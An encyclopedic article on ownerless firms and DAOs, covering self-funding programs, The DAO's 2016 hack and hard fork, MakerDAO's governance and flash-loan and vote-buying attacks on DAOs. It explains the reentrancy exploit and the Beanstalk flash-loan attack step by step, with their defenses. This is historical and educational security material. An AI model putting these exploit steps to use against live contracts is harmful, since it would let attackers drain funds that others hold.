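# Ownerless firms on the blockchain: autonomous organizations and AI agents that hold cryptocurrency

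## What an ownerless firm would be and what it is built from

An ownerless firm is an entity that holds assets and does business while no person owns or manages it. An ordinary company does not qualify, however much it automates, because shareholders own it and directors run it. The idea took shape in the first years after the digital currency Bitcoin appeared in 2009, when programmers noticed that software could receive and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. They sketched a file-storage service that would pay its own hosting bills, a taxi that would keep its own fares, and a corporation with code in place of a board. Developers have since tried to build several versions, including The DAO, a 2016 investment fund that ran on code. People now also describe AI agents, programs that use language models to take actions as well as produce text, as ownerless firms.

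### Money that a program can hold

A blockchain is a ledger of accounts and transactions that many computers maintain together. The computers follow a shared procedure for agreeing which transactions count, so the operator of one machine cannot rewrite the record or turn it off. Bitcoin's blockchain mostly records payments. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, also stores and runs programs called smart contracts. The network runs them exactly as written, and they can hold and send funds. Many smart contracts let an administrator replace their code. An immutable contract is one that nobody can alter or switch off, including its authors.

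The documentation page *Ethereum accounts* divides accounts into two types, both of which can receive, hold and send funds. An "externally owned" account has a private key, a secret number that authorizes payments, and whoever has the key controls the account. Code controls a contract account, so the money in it needs no custodian. As Oettler explains in *Account Types*, a contract has no private key and runs only when an externally owned account sends it a transaction.

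Banks require a named customer, so a program can use a bank account only through a person or company. Reason's *Jerry Brito on the Coming Robotic World* describes Daniel Suarez's 2006 novel *Daemon*, in which a program outlives its creator and reaches his fortune through shell corporations. On a blockchain, a program doesn't need shell corporations, because it can generate a random private key and compute an address from it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the university research group IC3 (the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts), lists people's ability to open accounts and transfer funds without registration or identification among cryptocurrency's characteristic features. The drawback is that anyone who copies the key can also spend the money, because the network accepts any valid transaction signed with that key, whether it comes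 from a thief or the rightful holder.

A wallet is the software and keys through which a person or program controls blockchain addresses. A multisig is a wallet that pays out only when a set number of key holders sign, such as three out of five. A token is a tradable unit that a smart contract tracks. Governance tokens carry votes over an organization's rules or funds, and stablecoins are tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. A company usually issues the stablecoin and holds reserves against it, so an ownerless firm that holds stablecoins usually depends on a company. Allen and colleagues cite the analysis firm Chainalysis, which reported that issuers often freeze funds when they learn of illicit use.

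### From a storage program to a corporation without a board

The basic idea predates cryptocurrency. In *autonomous agents*, a post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, Back (1998) proposed a market for processor time, bandwidth and disk space in which programs distributed across the internet could pay for what they used. The Bitcoin Wiki's *Agent* credits the first version that used Bitcoin to a 2011 forum post by a user called julz. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, worked out an example in the same discussion.

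*StorJ* (Maxwell, 2011) describes a file-storage service run by a program. A customer pays at least enough bitcoin for 24 hours of hosting and one download, and the balance falls with each day of storage and each byte of traffic. When the balance goes negative, downloads stop. If it stays negative too long, the program deletes the file. Hosting companies had begun to accept bitcoin and sell servers through automated interfaces, so the program could use its revenue to rent another server and start a copy of itself there.

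The program is too simple to find new hosts, so Maxwell has it buy that knowledge from people. It advertises for a script that will install a copy on an unfamiliar hosting service, and anyone who offers one must also put up more than the full cost of the launch. The parent program tests the child, sends it customers and collects a share of its profits. If the child stops paying or customers complain, the parent shuts it down and keeps the funds. If the child does well, the parent repays the investor with interest and gives up its control. The program doesn't need to recognize bad offers, because the terms make cheating unprofitable. Maxwell thought such a program would deal with people "as a peer, not as a tool".

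Mike Hearn, a former Google engineer who also worked on Bitcoin, spoke on machines as economic agents at Edinburgh's Turing Festival on 23 August 2013 (date from Duivestein 2014, *THE FUTURE OF MONEY*). His best-known example is a driverless taxi that owns itself, which he presented as a thought experiment in the BBC's *Could driverless cars own themselves?* Cars would bid for passengers in an online market and keep only a thin margin. They would pay for fuel, insurance and repairs, and hire programmers, testing each update on half their pick-ups before adopting it. Cars with surplus earnings would pool them to order a new car from a factory, and the new car would pay them a share of its profits until it had repaid this "birth loan". A car that could not afford fuel would go bankrupt and become salvage. Hearn chose bitcoin because banks might struggle with such a customer.

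Hearn thought an ownerless car would save the profit that a fleet company would otherwise take from each ride. David Bailey, a car-industry specialist at Aston Business School, told the BBC that fleets would still outcompete ownerless cars because they buy and build at scale. His objection is economic, so an ownerless car might be technically feasible and still lose its passengers to cars with owners. Hearn himself expected a few large companies to dominate the roads.

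The corporate version got its name in September 2013, when, according to *Bitcoin and the Three Laws of Robotics* (Stan Larimer, 2018), the programmer Dan Larimer coined "decentralized autonomous corporation". Vitalik Buterin, later a co-founder of Ethereum, adopted the term within two weeks. In *Bootstrapping A Decentralized Autonomous Corporation*, Buterin (2013) asked whether a company could remove its managers and keep its workers, the reverse of factory automation. The company's mission statement would become code that earns revenue, pays people for tasks and finds hardware to run on.

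His first difficulty was who would run the code. If it runs on one machine, that machine's owner can switch it off or edit it to send himself all the corporation's money. Spreading the computation over many machines, as Bitcoin does, removes that owner's power. But Bitcoin's method depends on every participant seeing everything, and the corporation has to keep its private key secret.

A multisig looked like the obvious remedy: a thousand computers each hold a key, and any 501 can authorize a payment. At about 70 bytes a signature, though, one payment would take up 35 kilobytes, while Bitcoin's standard software at the time refused by default any transaction with a script above 10,000 bytes. A multisig also protects only money, and a corporation may have other secrets. Buterin preferred secure multiparty computation, which rests on a technique called Shamir's secret sharing. To split a secret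 number $s$ so that any $K$ of the pieces recover it and $K-1$ do not, one picks a polynomial with random coefficients,

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + \dots + a_{K-1}x^{K-1},$$

and gives computer number $i$ the value $f(i)$. Any $K$ points fix the curve, and the curve's value at zero is $s$. The recovery is just a weighted sum, $s = \sum \lambda_i f(i)$. A Bitcoin public key is the private key multiplied by a fixed point $G$ on an elliptic curve, so the same weights work on the public side: $sG = \sum \lambda_i\,(f(i)\,G)$. A thousand computers can thus create an address together, and by a longer procedure sign payments from it, while no single one ever sees the key. The work grows with the cube of their number, from 1,000 steps for ten computers to a billion for a thousand, which Buterin put at roughly the practical limit. The scheme still fails if 501 operators collude.

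By the following spring several groups were using overlapping names for these entities, and Buterin (2014), in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More*, tried to sort them out. His grid classifies an entity by whether people or software make the decisions at its centre, and whether people or software do the work at its edges.

| | People at the edges | Software or machines at the edges |
|---|---|---|
| **People at the centre** | Ordinary organizations, and "decentralized organizations" that keep their rules on a blockchain | Robots |
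| **Software at the centre** | Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) | Fully autonomous AI |

A DAO in this sense makes its own decisions and hires people to do what software cannot. It can reward them from its "internal capital", meaning property that the DAO itself owns. A second grid covers entities without internal capital. The file-sharing system BitTorrent, for instance, counts as a decentralized application because it has none.

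Buterin found it hard to distinguish a DAO from a decentralized organization, because whoever controls the information a program acts on controls the program. If all the suppliers of a corporation's data agreed to report that a payment of its entire balance to one address had bought ten years of computing power, the code would run correctly and the corporation would lose its money. By his test, collusion among members is a bug in a DAO but a feature in a decentralized organization, where members are supposed to get their way. Bitcoin had already failed this test once. In 2013 a mismatch between software versions split its ledger into two branches, and the operators of the large mining pools, which supply the network's computing power, agreed in a chat room to abandon one. The other overtook it after six hours. Buterin still classed Bitcoin as a DAO, though an imperfect one. His test depends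 on what users regard as legitimate, which cannot be determined by reading the code.

Common usage has since moved toward the top row of the grid. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (Hassan and De Filippi, 2021) defines a DAO as a blockchain-based system that lets people coordinate and govern themselves through self-executing rules. A DAO keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts, and holders of governance tokens usually steer it by voting. Most entities now called DAOs therefore have people at the centre, so the label alone is not evidence that an entity is ownerless.

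### Owners, managers, employees and off-switches

Promoters of these schemes tend to claim that the firm has no owner, no manager and no employees, and that nobody can stop it. Each of these claims can be true without the others.

An entity has no owner when nobody has a claim to its surplus or a right to sell the whole. Charities already work this way, though they have trustees and paid staff. Whether an entity has a manager depends on who decides, day to day, what to do with its assets. The Larimers' corporations were to run without managers, but they had owners, since the shares paid dividends. An entity can also have employees without having an owner or a manager. Hearn's taxi has neither and still hires programmers, while a holding company with no staff belongs to its shareholders. Nor does having no outside owner make an entity impossible to stop. Hearn's taxi owns itself but can be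 towed away. A computer virus, which Buterin gives as an example of an existing autonomous agent, comes fairly close to being unstoppable, though it owns nothing.

An ownerless firm, as defined here, has no owner and no manager. It may employ any number of people, and the police may be able to close it quickly. Stan Larimer's 2013 essay, which Hassan and De Filippi quote, went much further. It said that his corporations would run "without any human involvement" and, as for regulating them, "happily you can't". Running without people would not by itself put a firm beyond regulation.

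The definition is hard to apply when an entity's papers don't match who controls it. Maxwell imagined that his storage program might order incorporation papers through a web form and set up subsidiaries that its users would technically own, under a charter that left them little authority. It is just as easy to set up an entity whose documents name no owner while one person holds the private key. In both cases, what people can do with the entity is more informative than what its papers call them.

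### What kind of autonomy

"Autonomous" is as confusing a term as "ownerless". In their survey, Allen and colleagues examine the claim that an AI agent becomes autonomous once it has a wallet and can earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They trace the confusion to two research traditions that use the word differently. In AI research, an autonomous system acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, which they call intelligence autonomy. In blockchain research, an autonomous program is one that people cannot easily tamper with, censor or shut down, which is execution autonomy. A wallet automates an agent's payments and trades, so that a person need not approve each step, but it does not make the agent more capable or harder to switch off. Ordinary finance can offer the same automation through interfaces that programs already use. Allen and colleagues see a narrower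 advantage in blockchains, which is that the payment network can treat an agent's transactions the same as a person's. Their team includes staff of several blockchain companies, so their assessment is hardly hostile to the technology.

A vending machine is merely automated. It sells goods by a fixed rule with no employee present, but its owner can change the prices, empty the cash box or unplug it.

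An immutable contract can accept one token and pay out another at a price set by a formula. Such a contract is no more intelligent than the vending machine, but it has a great deal of execution autonomy because nobody holds a key to it or can edit it. If its code also reserves no revenue for anyone, it meets the definition of an ownerless firm, though only in a very thin sense. It never looks for business, and it has no hosting bill because its users pay the network's fees. It can keep running as long as the blockchain underneath it does, and some blockchains are more reliable than others. According to Allen and colleagues, Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, while some other chains have had repeated ones.

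A chatbot that runs on a rented server and can spend from a wallet is the reverse case. It has intelligence autonomy, since the model may choose purchases its operator did not expect. But it has almost no execution autonomy, because the operator can rewrite its instructions or copy the private key, and either the operator or the hosting company can stop the server.

The ambitious versions of the ownerless firm need both kinds of autonomy in one entity. *Bootstrapping An Autonomous Decentralized Corporation, Part 2* (Buterin, 2013) had already paired the capacity to think with the capacity to hold capital. The two are hard to combine because blockchains handle heavy computation badly and, as Allen and colleagues note, do not keep data confidential by default. The model and its key therefore normally sit on a machine that somebody runs, which was already the problem in 2013. One proposed answer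 is the trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

### Five questions

Whether a given entity is ownerless comes down to five questions, and Maxwell's storage program shows what each one picks up.

1. Who can change the rules? The program accepts new code from strangers after trying it in simulation, and Maxwell concedes that bad code might detect the simulation and behave well until it is over. The Bitcoin Wiki would confine new code until enough long-standing customers had reviewed and signed it, which gives those customers the power of a board. For a smart contract the answer may be an administrator or a token vote. It may also be the users of the whole blockchain, who can adopt a hard fork, a change of rules that binds only those who install the new software and can split the chain in two.

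2. Who can move the money? The program's wallet sits on rented disks, where a dishonest host could copy the key. Maxwell's precaution was to send funds only to hosts where earlier copies had survived for a long time.

3. Who can cut off supplies? The program needs servers, a domain name and buyers for its bitcoin. Each supplier is an off-chain chokepoint: a company, official or service outside the code that can freeze an entity's funds or withhold something it needs.

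4. Who takes the surplus? Investors in a new copy get their money back with interest, and the parent takes a share for a while. After that the earnings stay in the program and pay for more copies. An entity that issues tokens will usually have a different answer, because someone holds the tokens and can sell them.

5. Who is liable? Hassan and De Filippi report a common view that an autonomous organization cannot be a legal person, because legal personhood requires identified people who answer for what the entity does. Maxwell thought about the law mainly as protection, with users and investors suing anyone who defrauded the program. He did not say whom a court should pursue over an illegal file on its disks.

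## The DAO of 2016 and the decision to reverse its loss

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose members were to pick its investments by vote, without directors or staff. It sold tokens for 28 days from 30 April 2016 and took in about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, worth roughly $150 million. More than 18,000 people came to hold its tokens, and in May the fund held nearly 14% of all ether issued by then. Within three weeks of the end of the sale, someone used a flaw in the code to take about a third of the money. A month later, most of Ethereum's users adopted a change to the blockchain that returned the money.

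### A fund without managers

Christoph Jentzsch (2016), of the German start-up Slock.it, wrote most of The DAO's code and explained it in a white paper, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization to Automate Governance*. Buyers sent ether to a smart contract and received tokens, which carried votes and a claim on the fund's future earnings. The thousands of token holders owned The DAO, so it was not an ownerless firm. Jentzsch wanted it to run without managers because the people who run a company don't always follow its rules or agree on what the rules require.

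The contract could hold ether and send it, and not much else. To get anything built, the members had to hire a contractor. Any holder could submit a proposal, with a deposit that The DAO kept if too few members voted. Members then had at least two weeks to debate, and they voted in proportion to their tokens. A payment needed a majority and a minimum turnout, or quorum, which rose with the sum requested:

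$$\text{quorum} = \frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\text{ether requested}}{\text{all ether The DAO has ever received}}$$

A proposal requesting a trivial sum needed votes from 20% of all tokens, one requesting a tenth of The DAO's ether needed 23.3%, and one requesting all of it needed 53.3%. If no proposal reached its quorum for more than a year, the 20% minimum fell to 10%.

A quorum doesn't stop a majority from voting itself the whole fund. Jentzsch's remedy was to let a holder who disliked a proposal split off, moving their share of the ether into a new DAO. A split needed no quorum or deposit. It was debated for seven days, compared with at least fourteen for a payment, so holders could leave before a payment they opposed went through.

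But members who weren't paying attention would not leave in time. To protect them, Jentzsch added a curator, who kept the list of addresses that The DAO could pay. In practice, a group of volunteers shared the job and checked the contractors' identities. Jentzsch conceded that the role carried "considerable power". Holders could vote for a new curator, but a minority that lost the vote could get its own curator only by moving its share to a new DAO.

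Several of the curators also worked on Ethereum. According to Motherboard's *The biggest hacker whodunnit of the summer*, Buterin wrote on Twitter on 28 May that the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of the network's development, was not involved in The DAO and that the curators were acting as private individuals.

### Ten ether, withdrawn five times

Academic researchers had warned investors before the sale closed. Among other things, Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016) described how an attacker could follow a departing member into a new DAO, because every split was visible on the public blockchain. The departing member, as curator of the new DAO, could refuse to approve the attacker's proposals, but the researchers expected confusion and human error.

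On 9 June the developer Peter Vessenes described a bug in many Ethereum contracts that lets a recipient call a contract again before the contract has finished paying. Three days later Stephan Tual, one of The DAO's creators, wrote that the bug did not put the fund at risk (WithSecure, 2016). Developers had proposed fixes by 14 June but could not install them without the members' approval.

Suppose a fund with this bug holds 100 ether, 10 of which belong to the attacker. To pay a withdrawal, the fund's code looks up the caller's credit, sends that amount and then sets the credit to zero. The recipient can be a smart contract, whose code runs when it receives ether. The attacker has written that code to request another withdrawal. The fund has sent the 10 ether but has not yet set the credit to zero, so it sends another 10.

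| Request | Credit on the books | Ether sent | Ether left in the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

After the fifth payment, the attacker's contract stops requesting withdrawals. The five unfinished withdrawals then finish, and each sets the credit to zero, but the attacker already has 50 ether. A programmer can prevent this by setting the credit to zero before sending the payment, so that the credit is already zero when the second request arrives.

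The flaw was in The DAO's code for splitting, which Daian (2016) analyzes line by line in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*. The attacker proposed a split titled "Lonely, so Lonely" and waited out the seven days. When the split ran, the code moved the attacker's share of the ether to a new DAO, paid out any rewards due, and only then reduced the attacker's balance. The reward payment was tiny, but it triggered the attacker's contract, which called the split again.

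A single chain of calls could repeat the payment only about 30 times before the code erased the attacker's token balance. To get around this limit, the attacking contract sent its tokens to a second address at the end of each chain, so The DAO's code zeroed an account that was already empty. The contract then moved the tokens back and started over.

Daian thought reviewers had missed the flaw because they checked functions one at a time, and each looked safe by itself. He found that version 1.1 of the code, which included a fix to the reward function, was still open to attack, so approving it promptly would probably not have saved the money.

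On 17 June the attacker took 3.6 million ether, worth about $53 million at the time. Fortune (2016) reported an open letter, supposedly from the attacker. The writer put the exact sum at 3,641,694 ether, thanked The DAO for the "reward", and said they had only used a feature they found in the code that paid extra ether for splitting.

### Twenty-seven days to respond

The attacker could not spend the ether at once because it was in a new DAO. This DAO ran the same code as the old one, so it began with a fundraising period during which it made no payments. On the day of the theft, Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability*, put the wait at about 27 days. The wait also kept the stolen ether in one known place. If the attacker had been free to sell it immediately, it would have reached innocent buyers, and a reversal would have taken it from them.

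Buterin's post proposed a soft fork, a stricter rule that miners could enforce among themselves. Miners, who at the time added blocks to Ethereum's chain, would reject any transaction that lowered the balance of The DAO or its offshoots. Past transactions would stand, and the ether would stay frozen while people discussed what to do with it.

The rest of the fund was still exposed to anyone who copied the attack. Griff Green, The DAO's community manager, organized a group of friendly hackers, who used the same flaw to drain the remaining ether into a DAO of their own. That ether had originally been worth about $100 million. The members had not voted to authorize the operation. Technically, it was the same act as the theft, and the members had to trust the group to return the money. Meanwhile, the attacker had voted for other members' split proposals, gaining a foothold in the new DAOs those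 members were moving to.

On 24 June, Szilágyi (2016) put the decision on the freeze to the community in *DAO Wars*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog. Miners already controlled the gas limit, which caps the computation in each block, and would vote by setting it. The soft fork would take effect if the limit was no higher than 4 million when the chain reached block 1,800,000, around 30 June.

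Two days before that date, Hacking Distributed (2016) explained why the plan was dangerous. Ethereum charges a fee, called gas, for every step of computation, even when a transaction fails. Under the soft fork, a miner would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched the frozen ether, and then discard it without collecting a fee. An attacker could send a transaction that ran a million steps of useless computation and then called the frozen DAO, without paying anything. Enough such transactions could leave most blocks empty. Checking the code in advance wouldn't help, since an attacker can easily disguise the address a program will call.

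Lange (2016) confirmed the problem for the Foundation the same day in *Security Alert* and rated its likelihood and severity as high. According to the DAO Wiki, the fund's documentation site, miners quickly raised the gas limit above 4 million and the soft fork lapsed.

The remaining options were a hard fork or no fork at all. Hacking Distributed estimated that without a fork, The DAO's investors would lose between 30% and 100% of their money, depending on the outcome of the contest between the two groups of hackers. It judged a hard fork to be technically the cleanest and most secure option, but declined to argue about the principle.

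### A coin vote and two chains

On 15 July, the Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016) announced how the Foundation would choose the default setting in Geth, its widely used Ethereum software. A community website called carbonvote would weight votes for and against the fork by the ether each voter held, and the count would close at block 1,894,000. The post attributed the haste to a lack of time.

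Holders of 4,542,416 ether voted on the fork, a turnout of 5.5% of the roughly 82 million ether in existence. About 87% of the voting ether was in favor, which was less than 5% of all ether, and a quarter of the yes votes came from a single address. The DAO's own formula would have required a turnout of about 30% to approve a payment as large as the theft. The comparison is loose because ether holders and DAO members were different electorates, and the vote settled only a default that any user could change.

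The hard fork took effect on 20 July, at block 1,920,000. It moved the ether from The DAO and its offshoots into a contract whose only function let token holders withdraw their share. The new software changed the balances at that block without a signature from anyone's private key, and it left the attacker's transactions in the chain's history. This worked because the network's users had agreed to treat the ether as belonging to someone else.

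Some miners and users refused the new software and kept running the old chain, which became Ethereum Classic. The theft was not reversed on that chain. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now had a balance on both chains. Until January 2017, a payment made on one chain could also go through on the other because both accepted the same transactions.

The friendly hackers also controlled money on the old chain. On 10 August they sent 2.9 million of its coins to Poloniex, an exchange, to sell them for ether. They had converted 14% when Poloniex froze the rest, which it returned on 30 August. The group then set up a refund contract on the old chain. Although nobody could quietly change the rules of either chain, a single exchange was able to hold up most of a rescue fund for nearly three weeks.

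Ethereum Classic still operates, but it was easier to attack than Ethereum because it had much less mining power. In 2019 and again in 2020, attackers gained control of more than half of that power and spent the same coins twice. The losses were about $1.1 million in 2019 and more than $7 million in 2020.

### Whether the code should have stood

The most direct argument for reversal was that it would return stolen money to its owners and do little harm to anyone but the thief. Hacking Distributed added that The DAO's investors were among the earliest and most hopeful users of smart contracts, and that a heavy loss would set the whole field back. Another argument was the size of the theft, which left 3.6 million ether, more than 4% of the total supply, in the hands of someone hostile to many of the other holders. Supporters of the fork, including the Foundation, held that people will trust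 a network only if it has some way to intervene in extreme cases. The fork also compelled no one, since those who objected could stay on the old chain, and some did.

Opponents of the reversal argued that "code is law", meaning that whatever a contract allows is permitted. The letter in Fortune is the simplest version of this argument. The argument is hard to reconcile with the white paper, which describes the split as a way for members to withdraw their own share of the ether. A reader of that paper would not conclude that the members had agreed to give a third of the fund to whoever found the right sequence of calls. An ordinary court would probably consider what the members intended.

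Ethereum's selling point was that contracts would run exactly as written, so nobody would have to argue about intentions. People who want their agreements interpreted can already go to court, where there are rules of evidence and a right of appeal. The fork meant that people were interpreting a contract after all, without these safeguards. Some of those pressing for the fork also had a stake in the result. In *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, Todd objected to the pressure from Ethereum's developers and quoted a message of 17 June, signed with Tual's address at Slock.it, that asked for the identity of anyone organizing opposition to a hard fork. Todd read it as a veiled threat. He wanted ether holders to decide by vote, but turnout in the vote that followed was too low to settle whether the fork was legitimate.

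The concern about precedent has held up better as a warning about unequal treatment than as a general prediction. The DAO's members got their money back because they held a large part of the currency, the ether stayed in place for a month, and the network's best-known developers took up their cause. Few victims of a faulty contract could count on all three. Consistent with this, Buterin advised programmers on the day of the theft to avoid contracts holding more than about $10 million, except in systems whose value rested on social agreement and which a community could therefore easily hard-fork.

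An ownerless firm's immutable contract is only as fixed as the blockchain that records it. The DAO's code had no way to undo a payment, so its users reversed the loss by changing the blockchain itself. They needed a public campaign to do this, and they could not erase the version of the chain they rejected. Blockchain users can therefore take an entity's money away, though their power is weaker than a bank's ability to reverse a transfer.

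### What the regulator found

In a report published on 25 July 2017, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, so US securities law applied to their sale even though the seller was a "virtual" organization. US law treats an arrangement as a security when people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. The SEC therefore had to identify who had done the work of running the fund, and it named Slock.it, its founders and the curators.

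Slock.it's founders had written and promoted the code and chosen the curators, and they stepped in when the attack came. The curators decided which proposals reached a vote and in what order, and they could lower the quorum. Members could vote only on what the curators let through, so the SEC regarded their vote as largely a formality. The members were also numerous, scattered and pseudonymous, which made it hard for them to organize against the people in charge. In mid-May the largest investor held less than 4% of the tokens, and the top hundred together held 46%.

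The right to split is the best evidence on the other side, since few shareholders in an ordinary fund can withdraw their portion whenever they disagree. But splitting let members leave without giving them any control over those who stayed. The attacker also exploited the code that handled splits.

The SEC decided not to bring charges, but in its report it treated The DAO, which had no registered company behind it, as an issuer with the same duty to register its securities as any other. No court had to decide who would be liable for breaching that duty.

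### The ether nobody claimed

Most members took their money from the withdrawal contract, but some of the ether did not correspond exactly to anyone's tokens. Late buyers had paid a higher price per token, and the premium went into a separate account called extraBalance. Members who split off received none of this money, as the DAO Wiki's *How to split the DAO* warned. Curators took charge of repaying the premiums and other irregular sums through a multisig wallet. Nearly ten years later, about 75,000 ether remained, and six volunteers were informally looking after the keys.

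On 29 January 2026 the curators announced that they would use the funds to pay for work on Ethereum's security. Green, by then a curator, told Unchained that nobody had touched the funds and that they had "appreciated substantially". DL News valued the ether at more than $220 million that week. By 18 February a fall in ether's price had reduced its value to about $150 million, according to Cryptonewz (2026).

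*TheDAO Security Fund* (2026), a page on the grants site Gitcoin, sets out the plan. The fund stakes about 69,420 ether, which means locking it up with the computers that now validate Ethereum's transactions in return for a yield. Gitcoin put the yield at 3.5% to 4%, or some $8 million a year, though at the February price it would be closer to $5 million. The fund keeps the principal and spends the yield on audits, security tools, research and emergency response. A further 4,600 ether in the curators' multisig is available for grants immediately.

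The seven curators who oversee the strategy are Buterin, Green, Taylor Monahan of the wallet company MetaMask, Alex Van de Sande, Jordi Baylina, Pol Lanski and a security researcher known as pcaversaccio. Separate operators run the grant rounds. Some rounds use ranked-choice votes, some reward work already done, and some use quadratic funding, which matches private donations with a formula that favors projects with many small donors. The Ethereum Foundation's grants staff decide who is eligible, according to the news digest TodayOnChain, though Gitcoin's description doesn't mention this. The original token holders have no deadline for claiming what they are owed, and Gitcoin describes no other role for them.

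## MakerDAO, Beanstalk and who holds the votes

MakerDAO has lasted far longer than The DAO did. The Danish entrepreneur Rune Christensen founded it in 2014, and in December 2017 it began issuing DAI, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar. It renamed itself Sky in August 2024 and now also issues a second dollar stablecoin, USDS. Software makes its loans, but holders of its governance token set the terms. Whether it has a manager therefore depends on how many holders vote and how many votes each one has.

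### How MakerDAO issues dollars

A borrower deposits collateral, such as ether, in a smart contract, which creates new DAI and lends it to them. The collateral must be worth more than the loan. If the minimum ratio is 150%, a deposit of $300 in ether supports a loan of at most 200 DAI. If the ether falls to $280, the ratio drops to 140%, and anyone may call a function that sells part of the ether, pays off debt with the proceeds and rewards the caller. When a borrower repays, the contract destroys the DAI and releases the collateral. DAI stayed close to a dollar in its first year, even though ether lost more than 80% of its value.

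No loan officer approves the loans, but people still have to set the terms. Holders of the governance token, MKR, voted on which assets counted as collateral, the minimum collateral ratio and the interest borrowers paid. Sky now counts votes in a newer token, SKY. The code also needs programmers and price reports from outside the blockchain. In 2018 MakerDAO set up a foundation, run from Copenhagen, to fund work such as software development.

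MakerDAO was designed to have owners. Its contracts use surplus interest to buy MKR on the market and destroy it, so each remaining token is a claim on a larger share of the business. In 2018, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid $15 million for 6% of all MKR.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) compared the rules of 48 large DAOs on Ethereum and found that only MakerDAO had no fixed voting period. A MakerDAO proposal takes effect whenever it overtakes the leading proposal, even without a majority. Anyone can submit one, but the official voting site displays only proposals from "governance facilitators", who belong to the core team. Changes to the Atlas, Sky's rulebook, go through separate polls. In a poll that Sky (2026) posted on 29 June, an edit needed more yes votes than no votes and at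 least 480 million SKY in favor.

MakerDAO also has an emergency shutdown. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a set of holders can halt all transactions, and token holders then receive a share of the assets. This limits how much an attack already under way can take.

### What nine percent of the tokens can do

S&P Global gave Sky a B- credit rating, partly because of its "highly centralized governance". According to The Block's *S&P Global gives Sky Protocol 'B-' credit rating*, Christensen controlled 9% of the governance tokens. The Defiant reports that S&P believed low turnout left him in effective control.

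A 9% stake in MKR carries more weight when few other holders vote. Feichtinger and colleagues found that an average of 15.1% of all MKR took part in MakerDAO's five most recent votes before April 2024. At that turnout, someone voting 9% of the tokens casts about 60% of the votes. The 9% and 15.1% figures come from different dates, so this is only a rough guide to the holder's weight in any particular vote.

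OAK Research examined a vote that shows more directly how Christensen could use his voting power. The vote was linked to the Seal Engine, a feature that let holders borrow USDS against their MKR. Nearly all the votes came from three addresses, each with about 15,000 MKR. The addresses belonged to delegates, people who vote with tokens that others assign to them, and Christensen had assigned tokens to all three.

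Later, an emergency proposal made it much easier to borrow against MKR and scrapped a 5% fee for withdrawing it. Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* describes the change as a voting maneuver by Christensen and reports complaints about how quickly it passed. He said it was a defense and, according to Jakobson's *Rune Christensen Pushes Through Sky Changes to Prevent "Irreversible Catastrophe"*, accused a group of token holders of trying to take over the protocol. The group denied this. Even if he was right, other holders had little time to judge the threat for themselves.

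### A majority for the length of one transaction

Beanstalk, another stablecoin protocol, lost its treasury on 17 April 2022 to someone who held a majority of the votes for a single transaction. The attacker got this majority with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within the same transaction. The lender charges a fee but doesn't require collateral, because the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, if the repayment fails.

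Feichtinger and colleagues recount the attack, which worked as follows:

1. The attacker put forward a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine. Its code sent Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
2. The attacker borrowed about $1 billion and used it to obtain voting power.
3. This gave the attacker a two-thirds majority, enough to use an emergency function that carried out a proposal immediately.
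4. The proposal ran and paid out the treasury.
5. The attacker repaid the loan and kept what was left.

Beanstalk's losses came to about $182 million, and the attacker's profit to about $76 million.

A two-thirds rule looks demanding, but it only sets a price. Suppose that existing members have $V$ votes and that a newcomer can add $x$ votes by depositing money. The newcomer controls two-thirds when

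$$\frac{x}{V+x} = \frac{2}{3}, \quad\text{so}\quad x = 2V.$$

Anyone who can deposit twice as much as all existing members combined can pass any proposal. Few people have that much money, but a flash loan lets them borrow it for an instant.

The usual defense is for a DAO to record everyone's balance at a set point after a proposal appears and before voting starts. An attacker then has to hold the tokens across more than one transaction, which is impossible with a flash loan. In February 2020 researchers warned MakerDAO that an attacker with enough MKR, which a flash loan could then supply, might steal about $500 million in collateral and create unlimited DAI. That October a project called BProtocol borrowed ether through a flash loan, used it to borrow MKR, and voted through a proposal it wanted to speed up. MakerDAO then added safeguards.

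### Buying the votes instead

A delay does not stop an attacker who buys tokens and keeps them. Build Finance was a small DAO, formed in 2020 to fund new ventures. On 9 February 2022 a holder proposed giving themselves the power to create new BUILD, the DAO's governance token. Members warned each other in their chat channel and voted the proposal down. The next day the holder moved their tokens to another wallet and tried again. This time nobody noticed, and the proposal passed. The holder then created more than a billion BUILD and traded them for the other assets in BUILD's exchange pools, making about $470,000. Members asked for the money back but did not get it.

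A group gathered votes more slowly at Compound, a much larger DAO, and passed its own proposal. Compound runs a lending protocol and has issued 10 million governance tokens. Over the four months before July 2024, the group used 29 addresses to acquire large amounts of them, mostly through exchanges, and it also borrowed some from Compound itself. It ended up with more than 680,000 tokens, which was less than 7% of the total but about twice what members of Compound's forum suspected. Its first two proposals failed, but fewer people voted against each new one. On the third, the group cast 82% of its votes in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

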